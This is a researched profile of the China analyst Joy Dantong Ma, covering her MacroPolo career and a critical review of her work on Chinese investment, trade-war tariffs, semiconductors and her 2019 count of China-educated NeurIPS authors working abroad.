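# Joy Dantong Ma: her career and her research on China's technology and AI talent

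## Who is Joy Dantong Ma, and what is known about her career?

Joy Dantong Ma is a China analyst who worked at MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, in the late 2010s. She wrote there about Chinese investment in the United States, the trade war between the two countries, and semiconductors. Her best-known work is a July 2019 study of where China's artificial intelligence researchers end up. Ma looked at researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and estimated that about three-quarters of those with undergraduate degrees from China were working outside the country.

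Apart from her own articles, the public record of Ma's career consists of her name in a 2017 staff list and a job title in a magazine, and all of it concerns MacroPolo. The dated material runs from April 2017 to September 2019. The record doesn't show what she studied, when she left MacroPolo or what she does now.

### MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute

Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury Secretary, founded the Paulson Institute in 2011. It is a non-profit based in Chicago, with offices in Washington and Beijing, and works mainly on relations between the United States and China. Besides research, it has run programmes in conservation and green finance. MacroPolo was its in-house think tank.

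Evan Feigenbaum, then the institute's vice chairman, announced MacroPolo on 29 June 2017 in a letter to "fellow China-watchers", which the speakers' agency WWSG posted as *Introducing MacroPolo* (2017). He described a digital platform that would "decode China's economic arrival". It would cover how politics and economics shape each other in China, and China's economic ties with the United States, with particular attention to cross-border investment.

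Two new products led the launch. ReformPedia tracked the economic reforms that the Chinese Communist Party had promised at its Third Plenum, a 2013 leadership meeting. It combined a library of hundreds of policy documents, monthly assessments of whether the reforms were working, and a timeline due to run from 2013 to 2020, the official deadline for the reforms.

The other product, the FDI Gateway, was closer to what Ma was writing at the time. FDI stands for foreign direct investment, which gives a foreign company ownership or lasting control of a business, such as a factory or an acquired firm. The Gateway was designed to match Chinese investors with American states and firms, on the assumption that Chinese investment in American states was worth making easier. For Chinese companies, especially small private ones, it had fact sheets on each state's economy, labour conditions and business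 costs. For American states and firms, it had a database of actual and potential Chinese investors, which MacroPolo initially limited to publicly listed companies and private ones that had passed basic vetting.

MacroPolo also had a blog, Two Fen (Chinese for "two cents"), which launched with 12 posts on subjects from industrial policy to private equity. The MacroPolo site included the policy memoranda and investment case studies that the Paulson Institute's think tank had already published.

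Damien Ma, who was earlier a senior analyst at the political risk firm Eurasia Group, is usually credited with founding MacroPolo. MacroPolo's staff biography, *Damien Ma*, calls him its founder and managing director, and *Damien Ma* from Gavekal, a research firm where he is a senior adviser, says he founded and led it. An older MacroPolo team page says he "co-founded" it, without naming any co-founders. He now directs Carnegie China, a research centre based in Singapore, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma*.

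The think tank's interests changed over the years. Feigenbaum's launch letter does not mention artificial intelligence. MacroPolo later described its three core areas as political economy, technology and energy, and listed AI, technical standards, regulation and "human capital" (the supply of skilled people) under technology. In the same description, it criticized a fixation on competition for producing hype and obscuring how technology progresses. Its later output included a map of the electric vehicle supply chain and the Global AI Talent Tracker, a data project on where top AI researchers studied and where they work.

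MacroPolo closed in 2025. In a farewell notice on the archived MacroPolo site, the team attributed the closure to a decision by its parent body, the Paulson Institute, which after eight years would "focus its independent research on supporting its programs". The notice doesn't mention money or politics. It is undated, but the newest article on the site, about China and nuclear fusion, appeared on 28 January 2025, and Gavekal also gives the think tank's lifespan as 2017 to 2025. A 2026 version of the site, MacroPolo Archive, has altered text that puts the closure in 2024, which the fusion article rules out. The general "about" page with that date is now at the address where the archive once kept Ma's author page.

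### Her work there, 2017 to 2019

Ma's author page at MacroPolo lists 13 articles but has no biography. The earliest article, on a Chinese television maker's investment in Georgia, is dated 13 April 2017, eleven weeks before Feigenbaum announced the site. She may well have been working for the Paulson Institute before MacroPolo was made public, perhaps on material for its launch. No source gives the date she was hired.

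The launch letter is the first document that places her on the staff. Feigenbaum closed it by naming the team of seven: Annie Cantara, himself, Damien Ma, Joy Dantong Ma, Dinny McMahon, Matt Sheehan and Houze Song. He listed them alphabetically and gave no title for anyone but himself, so her rank can't be determined from the letter. He called the group "seasoned analysts", which suggests earlier experience, but did not say what any of them had done before.

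Her articles follow the news fairly closely. All five from 2017 are about foreign investment in America, including one on the factory that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn planned in Wisconsin. The FDI Gateway covers the same subject, but there is no record of whether she helped to build it. In 2018, as Washington and Beijing began to put tariffs on each other's goods, she turned mostly to trade, writing six articles that year, two of them with Damien Ma. Most of her articles have reading times of two to seven minutes. The exception is a November 2018 study of the American chip company Qualcomm and its troubles in China, which MacroPolo rated at 22 minutes. The author page lists two more articles from 2019, one in June on China's remaining options for retaliation in the trade war and one on 10 September on China's semiconductor industry.

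The study she is best known for is missing from that author page. MacroPolo published *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* on 30 July 2019, and the surviving copy on the think tank's site has no byline either. In a closing note, the writer says that the analysis rests on a database of NeurIPS authors "I created at MacroPolo". MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported the same analysis in 2019, with the same figures, and credited it to "Joy Dantong Ma, the associate director of MacroPolo". That is good evidence that the work was hers. She may have published other pieces that the author page leaves out.

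The magazine's description is the only source for Ma's title, and it does not establish when she became associate director or what the job involved. The title did not refer to one fixed role. MacroPolo's older team page lists Annie Inacker as associate director of the think tank, and she ran the creative side, including product design and web development. Ma's role was probably in research, since she wrote articles throughout and, by her own account, built the database behind the AI study herself.

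The MIT Technology Review article is also her only known press interview. In it, she regretted that an "AI race mentality" leads people to see the movement of scientists as a zero-sum game, when in her view both countries gain from it. She has no known podcast, talk or conference appearances. Her media presence is very small for someone whose figures reached a widely read technology magazine. Damien Ma, by contrast, has appeared on the BBC, NPR and CNBC, according to his MacroPolo biography.

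### Education, departure and later career

No available source documents where or what Ma studied. MacroPolo's older team page has biographies of four people, including degrees for some, but Ma is not one of the four.

Ma's departure can be dated only to within several years. The September 2019 article is the last on her author page, but that page lacks at least one piece, so it is weak evidence that she left then. She is also missing from *Our People*, an undated Paulson Institute staff list. The list almost certainly predates the closure, because it still has seven people with "Think Tank" in their titles. One of them is Amy Ouyang, a research associate, and MacroPolo's site has a short page under Ouyang's name from July 2023. If that page marks Ouyang's arrival, the staff list dates from between mid-2023 and early 2025, and Ma had left by then.

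Her absence from the list is unremarkable in itself. Feigenbaum, McMahon and Sheehan had also left, and of the seven people in the launch letter, only Damien Ma and Houze Song are listed under the same names.

No source confirms that Ma has ever held a post at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a nonpartisan organisation in the same city. Its 2026 *Staff Directory* does not list her, but she could have worked there earlier or held a role outside the staff. Her current employer and occupation are also unconfirmed.

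Joy Dantong Ma is easy to confuse with Joy Ma, a journalist who has written for the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom organisation. They share a surname and an interest in China, but nothing links them. According to her CPJ biography, Joy Ma graduated from Columbia University's journalism school and has worked in China and the United States since 2004. Her Columbia degree should not be used to fill the gap in Joy Dantong Ma's education.

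## What did she argue about Chinese investment, the trade war and semiconductors?

In many of her MacroPolo articles, Ma challenged an interpretation of the news, for example that Chinese investment in America had collapsed or that Wisconsin had overpaid for a factory. She looked for a different explanation in deal databases, customs records or company accounts. Her explanations of recent events have held up better than her expectations about the future.

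### Chinese investment in the United States

Her first article, MacroPolo's *How China’s Largest TV Maker Invested in Georgia to Globalize its Brand*, was about Hisense. She wrote that the company had been in the American market for about 15 years, mostly as a supplier to other brands, and was now building its own brand.

In June 2017, Ma argued in MacroPolo's *Why Tesla, Not Unocal, Is the Future of Chinese Investment* that Chinese companies investing abroad had shifted from energy to technology. She used Bloomberg deal data, which showed that Chinese takeovers in traditional energy peaked in 2012 and had fallen to $2.6 billion by 2016. Technology deals drew level with energy in 2014 and reached $39 billion in 2016. Many Americans still pictured state firms looking for oil, and the standard example was CNOOC, which tried to buy the American oil company Unocal in 2005 and gave up in the face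 of political opposition. Ma argued that this picture was about five years out of date and offered a newer example, the internet company Tencent, which had just put $1.8 billion into Tesla. She expected trouble between Washington, which worried about security, and Silicon Valley, which wanted the money. Her figures cover Chinese deals worldwide, so they are only indirect evidence about the United States.

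By July 2017, Beijing was restricting the largest overseas deals. In an article that month, Ma suggested that private equity and venture capital firms could step in for conglomerates such as Anbang, HNA and Wanda, according to China Daily's *Chinese outbound FDI slows but not going away* (2017).

In December 2017 Ma defended the investments Chinese firms had already made in the United States. A new MacroPolo database counted 2,376 Chinese-owned entities in 49 states, and she picked out some that few people would think of as Chinese. Roper, an appliance maker with about 1,250 workers in the small town of Lafayette, Georgia, became Chinese-owned when Haier bought GE's appliance business in 2016, and it was still hiring more than a year later. Wanda owned the AMC cinema chain, which had put in reclining seats, and HNA owned a company that served airline meals. She argued that customers should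 notice very little after a successful takeover. But Wanda and HNA turned out to be poor examples of stable owners. By June 2018 both had begun selling American properties under pressure from China's capital controls, according to Axios' *Why Chinese investment in the U.S. has plunged* (2018).

Her fullest article on investment, "Reversion to the Mean", came out that same month. By her count for MacroPolo, Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $55 billion in 2016 to just over $9 billion in 2017. But it had averaged about $8 billion a year before 2016, so 2016 was the unusual year. America's share of China's outbound investment also jumped in 2016, to nearly 29% from an average of 8.3% between 2009 and 2015, and then fell back.

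Ma attributed the spike to events inside China. In April 2014 the planning agency stopped requiring advance approval for most overseas investments under $1 billion, which let companies move faster. In August 2015 the central bank devalued the yuan by 2%, and investors who feared a further fall wanted assets abroad. Four private groups (HNA, Anbang, Wanda and Oceanwide) then spent about $34 billion on six American deals in 2016, more than 60% of that year's total. Ma saw this as part of a wider capital flight. China's foreign exchange reserves had dropped from nearly $4 trillion to $3 trillion, and she estimated that $40 billion had left through unrecorded channels. Beijing responded with strict capital controls and made an example of the four groups. She thought American hostility mattered less, because cross-border deals take so long to plan that politics could not explain such a sudden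 drop in investment.

She also wrote that 2016 would have been a fairly normal year without its eight biggest deals. That is a stretch, because excluding the four groups' six deals, Haier's $5.6 billion purchase and the $3.4 billion takeover of the printer maker Lexmark still leaves about $12 billion, 50 percent more than the usual figure.

Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks investment between the US and China, gave different figures, $46 billion for 2016 and $29 billion for 2017, which Global Trade reported alongside Ma's view. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Rhodium counts completed deals and some of those announced in 2016 probably closed in 2017. Investment then fell below its old average. Rhodium's figure for 2018 was $5 billion, or minus $8 billion after subtracting the American assets that Chinese owners sold, according to IREI, a real estate publisher.

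Much of that selling supports Ma's account of the causes, since Rhodium Group's *Arrested Development* (2018) attributes most of the early 2018 sales to pressure from Beijing to reduce debt. But American policy soon mattered more than she had acknowledged. A 2018 law widened the powers of CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign purchases for security risks. According to Rhodium Group's *Why Chinese FDI in the US Won’t Rebound*, regulatory scrutiny and the pandemic reduced investment further after that year, and China went from a top-five investor in 2016 to a marginal one. Ma was right that 2016 was a highly unusual year and that Beijing ended the surge, but wrong to think investment had stabilized.

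The Tesla forecast was less accurate, at least for the United States. Technology deals were among those that American regulators scrutinised most, and the wider CFIUS powers largely targeted venture capital and minority stakes, the channel she had expected to replace the conglomerates. Rhodium Group found that the few acquisitions that still go through, such as Centurium Capital's $400 million purchase of Blue Bottle Coffee, are in uncontroversial consumer goods.

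### The Foxconn factory in Wisconsin

In July 2017 President Trump announced that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles Apple's phones, would build a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin and create at least 3,000 jobs. Wisconsin had promised about $3 billion in incentives, and its fiscal office calculated that the state would not break even until 2042–43. Ma defended the deal in MacroPolo's *Why Wisconsin’s Foxconn Deal is Better Than You Might Think* (2017).

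She mainly argued that the state would pay only after Foxconn delivered, and she compared the package to credit card rewards. Over 15 years, the state would give Foxconn $17 for every $100 in wages it paid to full-time workers in Wisconsin earning at least $53,875 a year. It would also give Foxconn $15 for every $100 of capital equipment, for up to seven years. These were formally tax credits, but manufacturers in Wisconsin paid almost no state tax, so Foxconn would get cash.

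Ma contrasted this with Zhengzhou, a Chinese city that had spent over $2 billion upfront on housing and production facilities for Foxconn. Zhengzhou got a plant with more than 200,000 workers, who filled a new district that American television had called a ghost city. She accepted that Wisconsin's plant would be far smaller, and that Foxconn might decline or leave within the 25 years the state needed to recover its money. She still expected an immediate boost from the jobs and construction.

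Others doubted this from the start. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, quoted the economist Timothy Bartik, who had seen no evidence that the project would be as transformative as its supporters hoped. Williams (2019) acknowledged in *Revisiting the Foxconn Agreement* that by December 2019 Foxconn's plans were uncertain and had changed, but he rejected a rival estimate that the subsidy might cost the state's economy tens of billions of dollars. In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn replaced the contract with a much smaller one, for $672 million of investment and 1,454 jobs.

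Ma picked out the most important clause, which made the credits depend on hiring and spending. Because of it, the state did not owe billions for a factory that Foxconn never built. The clause did not protect local governments, which had spent their own money preparing the site. But she was wrong in her larger claim that Foxconn's record in Zhengzhou was a reason to expect a big effect in Wisconsin.

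### Tariffs and retaliation

Ma and Damien Ma wrote for MacroPolo that the Trump administration's early 2018 tariffs on imported washing machines were really aimed at two South Korean companies, Samsung and LG, which made many of their washers in China. Many commentators had called the tariffs the opening of a trade war with China. The Mas argued that tariffs on one country at a time would always arrive too late, because the companies could move production. By the time the Obama administration imposed duties on Korean washers from Mexico in 2013, exports from Mexico had dwindled. By 2018 production was shifting again, from China to Vietnam and Thailand. The earlier duties had also done little for Whirlpool, the American firm that had asked for them, whose share of the US appliance market stayed near 47% from 2008 to 2016.

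This was a good account of the earlier duties, but the 2018 tariff covered washers from every country, so moving production from China to Vietnam no longer avoided it. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, washer prices rose by about 12% compared with other appliances in the first half of 2018, and so did the prices of dryers, which had no tariff but which people often buy with a washer. The two authors had written about factories and market shares and did not discuss prices.

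In MacroPolo's *Steel Tariffs’ Chilling Effect on American Manufacturing* (2018), Ma pointed out that about 140,000 Americans made steel, while 6.5 million worked in industries that used it. A 25% tariff raises the price of imported steel and lets American steelmakers charge more too, but foreign factories still buy steel at the old price. Ma argued that some American manufacturers would therefore import parts ready-made instead of making them at home.

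Ma worked through the effect of the steel tariff with the help of Mike Schmitt, who owned a 150-person metalworking company in Ohio. His suppliers in China were cheap but made many faulty parts, so the choice of supplier depended on how many he could throw away before the saving disappeared. Ma's figures fit a simple formula. If a foreign part costs a fraction *r* of the American one and the American factory scraps 1% of its output, the foreign part is the better buy as long as its defect rate is below 1 − 0.99*r*. Ma assumed that foreign labour cost half as much as American labour, which in effect set *r* at 0.5 and the limit at 50.5%. Before the tariff, a foreign factory with a 60% defect rate would therefore lose the order. After the tariff, its steel is also 25% cheaper than American steel, so *r* falls to 0.375, the limit rises to about 63% and the order goes abroad.

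The calculation exaggerates the effect, because it takes both savings off the whole cost of the part. If labour and steel each make up half of the American cost, *r* falls only from 0.75 to 0.625 and the limit rises from about 26% to 38%. The factory with 60% defects loses the order either way. The tariff still has an effect in the direction Ma described, but it is too small to move the lottery machines in her example.

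Her broader prediction was right. According to EconoFact, the steel industry had only about 1,000 more jobs in November 2019 than when the tariffs began. *More Costly Steel Tariffs on the Horizon*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, cites several studies in which the costs to steel-using firms and their workers far exceeded the gains.

In July 2018 Ma looked at the other side of the trade war. China bought only $130 billion of American goods a year, so it could not match American tariffs dollar for dollar. For MacroPolo she estimated what three other kinds of retaliation would cost:

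- **Goods.** China extends its 25% tariff to $100 billion of American goods. Ma assumed that exports fall by 1.5% for every 1% rise in price, the low end of economists' estimates. A 25% rise then cuts exports by 37.5%, or about $38 billion.
- **Services.** China puts 25% on $50 billion of services, mainly tourism and education. Chinese tourists can easily choose Tuscany over Napa, so the drop is quicker and steeper, at $37 billion. Ma called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It implies a response to price about twice as strong as for goods.
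- **American companies in China.** Beijing encourages boycotts or disrupts operations, as happened to Japanese firms in 2012 during a dispute over islands. Apple, Starbucks and Nike were easy targets, while Boeing and Intel were hard to replace. If sales at the vulnerable companies fell by 20%, they would lose $73 billion.

Ma added these up to $148 billion, or 0.74% of US GDP. The sum is flawed because nearly half of it is revenue that American companies earn inside China, most of which is not part of US GDP. At the profit margin implied by her figures ($31 billion on $500 billion of revenue), the companies would lose about $4.5 billion in profit in the third scenario.

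In a September 2018 article for MacroPolo, she and Damien Ma also warned that American tariffs could hurt brands that sell directly to young consumers online.

In MacroPolo's *Is China Running Out of Retaliatory Ammunition in the Trade War?*, Ma pointed out that China still had $44 billion of American goods left to tax, though many people thought it had almost none. By June 2019 China had put tariffs on $110 billion of American goods, but its customs recorded $154.4 billion of imports from America, more than the American figure. She went through the tariff lists and found that 1,138 types of untaxed goods, such as kraft paper and scrap copper, made up $23 billion of the remainder. The other $21 billion came from just two types, large aircraft and processor chips, which China had spared because it could not easily buy them elsewhere. She called taxing them the "nuclear option" and thought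 it conceivable if Trump taxed all Chinese exports.

This is the most useful of her trade articles because anyone could check it line by line. It is harder to judge as a forecast, since she gave no date or probability. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% and China raised tariffs on American goods to 125%, with exclusions on both sides, according to the encyclopedia article *China–United States trade war*. This was close to her extreme case, but with much higher rates. Her two articles on retaliation also left out a form of retaliation that Beijing used that year, restricting exports of rare earth metals.

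### Qualcomm and China's chip industry

In MacroPolo's *From Windfalls to Pitfalls* (2018), Ma traced Qualcomm's dealings with China back to 1992. In July 2018 China had in effect blocked the company's purchase of NXP, another chipmaker. Ma thought this clash had been building for years, though many people blamed the trade war.

Qualcomm owned the key patents on CDMA, one of two competing ways to carry many mobile calls at once. Most of the world had chosen the other, GSM, and Qualcomm needed China's huge market to catch up. Beijing preferred GSM because it came without heavy royalties, but accepted CDMA around 2000, when it wanted American support for joining the World Trade Organization.

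Third-generation mobile networks relied on CDMA technology, and almost every phone maker had to pay Qualcomm for its patents. Qualcomm charged up to 5% of the price of the whole phone, or up to $20 on a $400 phone. If the maker added a better camera and screen and sold the phone for $800, Qualcomm could collect $40 for the same patents. Most manufacturers also had to buy its chips. Chinese companies with thin margins complained, and after a 14-month investigation regulators fined Qualcomm $975 million and made it charge royalties on only 65% of the phone's price.

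China also concluded that it needed patents of its own. Its homegrown 3G standard failed, and China Mobile, which had to use it, lost 10% of the market. Huawei did better with 5G, winning a place in the new standard in 2016 for an error-correction method it had backed, alongside Qualcomm's. By 2018 Qualcomm got more than 60% of its revenue from China, which was also the country most likely to produce a company that could replace it.

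The history is good evidence that the conflict began before the tariffs, but it can't establish Ma's stronger claim that Beijing would have blocked the NXP deal even without a trade war. Her warning about customers becoming competitors was sound. Qualcomm has told investors that some Chinese phone makers have developed their own chips and that others may follow, according to Opportimes' *Qualcomm*. That risk disclosure doesn't show how many sales Qualcomm has lost.

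In MacroPolo's *Chip on the Shoulder* (2019), Ma asked how China might compete in chips after decades of state support had achieved little. China still bought 90% of its chips from foreign companies, at about $200 billion a year. The 90% figure looks about right, since Chinese-headquartered firms produced only about 6.6% of the chips the country consumed in 2021, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). Ma put China's 2014 chip fund at $50 billion, but IGCC's *China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy* gives $21 billion.

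Ma thought China's best opening was in AI chips, particularly ASICs, which are designed for a narrow set of tasks. American firms dominated the more general graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. An ASIC could be up to ten times as efficient as a GPU, by some estimates, and cost little to produce once designed. Because each ASIC was custom-made, many companies could enter the market at once, and China could offer them scale.

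This explains why Chinese firms would design such chips, but not who would manufacture them. She had noted in her Qualcomm study that few Chinese companies could make even 14-nanometre chips, and a new design doesn't solve that problem. Western export controls, which the 2019 article does not mention, have since made it harder to solve.

China's industry has nonetheless grown. IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China’s Semiconductor Industrial Policy* credits competition between local governments, each backing its own firms, for this growth despite sanctions. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24*, written shortly before China adopted its plan for 2026–2030, gives an overall picture of a "relentless steamroller". Ma's description of an industry with little to show for its subsidies is therefore out of date. Her case for ASICs is too vague to judge, because she described what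 China hoped for but never said how far she expected it to get.

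## How did she count China's AI researchers, and what did she find?

Using a sample from ten years of NeurIPS, Ma estimated that about three-quarters of the conference's China-educated authors worked abroad. The broad finding is convincing, but the percentages are less certain than they look, because her margins of error suggest she looked up fewer than 100 people.

### The earlier counts

MacroPolo had already written about AI researchers in ChinAI, an online series on what China needed to succeed in AI. MacroPolo's *Intro* to the series lists talent, data, companies and public policy as the four building blocks. *The Talent*, the series' page on researchers, reported that few authors at Chinese institutions won oral presentations at NeurIPS, which go to about 1% of submissions, although people with Chinese undergraduate degrees made up a significant part of the winning teams. There is no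 evidence that Ma wrote *The Talent*. It has no byline and is not listed on her author page, but that list is incomplete, since it also omits the July study.

The earliest count linked to Ma dates from April 2019. MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019) covered the 113 people who wrote the 30 papers chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2018. The surviving copy is unsigned, but a colleague's article from the following month, MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), credits the analysis to Ma. Sixty-eight of the 113 worked at American institutions, and 38 of those were foreigners. Ten of the 113 came from China. Nine of them were already in the United States, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there.

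In an article, the colleague extended the count to all 3,824 authors at the 2018 conference. The colleague researched the backgrounds of 69 people drawn at random from the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, and estimated that 955 authors, about a quarter of the total, came from China. Of these, 59% were at American institutions, 33% at Chinese ones and around 9% elsewhere.

### How many people did she look up?

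In July Ma widened the count to the 15,616 authors from the whole decade. She defined "Chinese" scientists as those who did their undergraduate studies in China. She estimated that there were 2,788 of them, of whom 2,054 worked outside China, including 1,712 in the United States.

In her closing note, Ma gives a 95% margin of error for each estimate and says that the sample follows a hypergeometric distribution, which applies when names are drawn from a finite list without being put back. If four names on a list of ten belong to China-educated authors, the first draw has a 4 in 10 chance of finding one. If it does, the second draw has a 3 in 9 chance. Each draw uses up part of the list, so the margin of error is slightly smaller than if the same name could be drawn twice.

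Ma did not give the size of her sample, but the margins allow an inference. Suppose she drew *n* names at random from the whole list of *N* authors and a share *p* turned out to be China-educated. The margin, as a fraction of the estimate, is then roughly:

1.96 × √[ (1 − *p*)/(*np*) × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]

The second fraction corrects for drawing without replacement. *N* is 15,616 and *p* is 2,788 divided by 15,616, or 17.9%. For the margin to be the 10% she reported, *n* has to be about 1,600.

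That would have meant researching 1,600 careers, and her other two margins are much too wide for a sample of that size. They do fit the method of the May article, which sampled only authors with Chinese surnames. Nearly nine in ten of those people were Chinese, so a few dozen were enough to estimate the total fairly closely, though not to determine where they all worked. If Ma drew 68 people from a list of about 3,300 authors with Chinese surnames, she would get all three margins.

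| Estimate | Margin Ma reported | Margin if she sampled 1,600 of all authors | Margin if she sampled 68 Chinese-surnamed authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,788 China-educated | ±10% | ±10% | ±10% |
| 2,054 working abroad | ±19% | ±12% | ±19% |
| 1,712 working in the US | ±23% | ±13% | ±23% |

She probably scaled up her totals from a sample that included 57 people with Chinese undergraduate degrees, of whom 42 worked abroad, 35 of them in the United States. Multiplying these numbers by 48.91 and rounding gives exactly her totals of 2,788, 2,054 and 1,712, and no smaller whole numbers fit. This is a reconstruction, and she may have used another method. A sample this small would include only about two China-educated authors from 2009, so her year-by-year figures must either come from a separate count or be very rough.

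If the reconstruction is right, 74% worked abroad, with a 95% range of about 62% to 85%, so even the low end is a clear majority. More than half of the talent probably did end up in America, but her claim of "well over half" is too strong. The central estimate is 61%, but the low end of her American figure, about 1,320 people, is 47% of the central total. That comparison is a little harsh because the two numbers come from the same sample and tend to be too high or too low together. Treating the result as 35 people out of 57 gives a range of 49% to 74%.

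The 15,616 "AI scientists" also probably include some people more than once. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* show about 3,400 accepted papers from 2013 to 2018. Acceptance figures for 2009 to 2012 are missing, but a 25% acceptance rate would add about 1,300 papers. Submissions in 2017 had roughly 3.4 authors each, according to NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017). At that rate, the ten conferences had about 16,000 author entries, close to Ma's total, with many people appearing more than once. In 2017, the roughly 10,000 author entries on submitted papers belonged to 7,844 people. If Ma's list did include repeats, researchers who published often had more weight in her results.

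### Was the growth as fast as it looked?

Ma wrote that China's AI talent had grown about tenfold in a decade, from about 100 authors in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. But the conference itself also grew over that period, from 1,105 submissions to 4,856, by Paper Copilot's count.

The China-educated share of authors rose more slowly, from 14% to about a quarter, MIT Technology Review reported. If 100 authors were 14% of the total, the 2009 conference had about 700 authors, compared with 3,824 in 2018. Had the share stayed at 14%, the number of China-educated authors would still have grown more than fivefold, to about 535. The rise in share was also large, multiplying that number by about 1.8, but the tenfold increase mostly reflects growth in the whole field.

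The magazine also noted that the biggest increase came between 2017 and 2018, "after the release of the national strategy", and attributed it mainly to second-tier universities that had opened AI programmes. China published the strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017 with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In her article, Ma does not connect the plan to the 2018 increase.

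The plan came too late to have had much effect. NeurIPS 2018 opened on 2 December 2018, according to Microsoft's *NeurIPS Conference Analytics*. That was only 17 months after the plan, too soon for anyone who started a four-year degree because of it to have graduated. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote for DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy, that the Chinese bureaucracy was only beginning to act on the plan in February 2018 and that technology companies had been investing heavily since well before it. The plan's main research fund, worth 870 million yuan, opened in October 2018, according to a study posted by CDTI (2023), Spain's innovation agency. By then the conference had presumably chosen its papers.

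Earlier policy is a more plausible explanation for the increase. Ma wrote that Beijing named AI a "special discipline" in 2012 and that dozens of universities then set up degree programmes. A student who enrolled that year could have graduated in 2016 and been early in a doctorate by 2018. But the conference also accepted about 50% more papers in 2018 than in 2017, which would have produced a large increase even without a change in policy.

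Publication data from outside the conference also suggest gradual growth. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) analysed 60 years of abstracts for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It found that output in both countries had grown at a very regular pace for decades. China's output grew faster until it caught up with America's, then grew at a similar rate.

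### What the count leaves out

NeurIPS is very selective, so Ma's results describe a small group of successful researchers. All ten Chinese authors with oral presentations in 2018 were in America or on their way there, compared with about two-thirds of all Chinese authors that year who were at institutions outside China. If this pattern extends to less selective venues, researchers who publish there, or who don't publish, are more likely to have stayed in China. The title of Ma's article says that China's "AI talent base" is leaving, but that group is much larger than the one she counted.

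The May article acknowledged that NeurIPS was "just one conference" and promised other measures, but MacroPolo used NeurIPS again for the 2020 Global AI Talent Tracker. The Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020) credits the tracker to Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the company Element AI made a wider count, covering 21 conferences, and found that about a third of 22,400 authors worked outside the country where they had earned their PhD.

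That figure is much lower than Ma's, but it measures something different and covers all nationalities. Ma counts someone with a first degree from Beijing, a doctorate from California and a job at Google as having left China, while Element AI counts the same person as not having moved.

The country where researchers did their undergraduate degrees is also an imperfect guide to where they are from. Ma's definition leaves out Chinese people who went abroad at 18, most of whom probably work abroad too, so a count by birthplace could show an even larger loss. It would also answer a different question, because Ma asked how many of the people taught at Chinese universities were still in the country.

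Other choices could have made the loss look too large. The May article assigned researchers to the country where their employer was headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. It also left out some people at Chinese institutions because their undergraduate records were missing. Ma doesn't explain in her article how she handled either problem. If she followed the same rules, the true share abroad was somewhat lower than three-quarters.

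### Why did so many leave?

Ma blamed Beijing's priorities, arguing that most government money had gone into training more people and too little into giving them reasons to stay. She saw the 2017 plan, which promised special recruitment channels and competitive pay for top scientists, as an admission of failure.

She had some evidence for the training half of this argument. China-educated authors had once come mainly from a few elite universities, such as Tsinghua and Peking, but by then they also came from places like Wuhan University and Dalian University of Technology. She offered no spending figures for the other half, and no evidence from people who had left. Recruiting talent was also not a new idea in 2017. Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, lists the transfer of technology and talent among the features the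 strategy shared with China's earlier science plans.

American graduate schools explain at least part of the loss. In the May sample, nearly 60% of the Chinese researchers had attended graduate school in the United States. Of those who had since moved to another employer, 78% were at American institutions, but that is only 11 of 14 people. Many of the people in Ma's count may have left China at 22 for a doctorate, before any Chinese employer could hire them. Only five of the ten Chinese authors in the April study had finished their graduate degrees, so some of the people she counted were probably still students, and their location in 2019 did not yet show where they would settle.

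*The Talent* includes a figure that fits Ma's explanation better. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory funded doctoral students at Chinese universities, and nearly half of those it chose in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas at some point. They had stayed in China for their doctorates, so American graduate schools can't explain why they left. Pay and working conditions may explain it, but the page gives no reasons.

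### Who gains when researchers move?

Ma thought that both China and the United States benefited from researchers moving between them. She told MIT Technology Review that many Chinese researchers take a PhD in the United States, spend the first part of their careers in China and later return to America. They write papers with people in both countries. She expected these contacts to lead to discussions of good practice, which would make it easier to agree on global standards for AI ethics.

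The April article supported open borders for a more competitive reason, arguing that America should "double down" on importing foreign talent because talent was the one area where it definitely led China. It criticised the Trump administration for making work visas harder to get, and warned that scientists who could not stay would go to America's competitors. If Ma wrote the article, as seems likely, she used the logic of the AI race three months before she criticised it. The two arguments are compatible, but an American could accept the April one without caring whether China benefits.

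Her numbers also fit the April argument better. If three-quarters of China-educated authors were abroad and most of those who trained in America stayed there, the back-and-forth career she described was not typical. China would then have to benefit mainly by working with researchers who had left.

Joint AI research between America and China has grown much more than between any other pair of countries, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), partly because Chinese researchers who trained in America keep in touch with colleagues there. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, found that the joint work also has more impact. The collaboration extends to AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), but most American safety research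 has no foreign co-authors, and the two governments cooperate far less than their scientists do. The last step in Ma's argument, from joint papers to shared standards, is still a hope.

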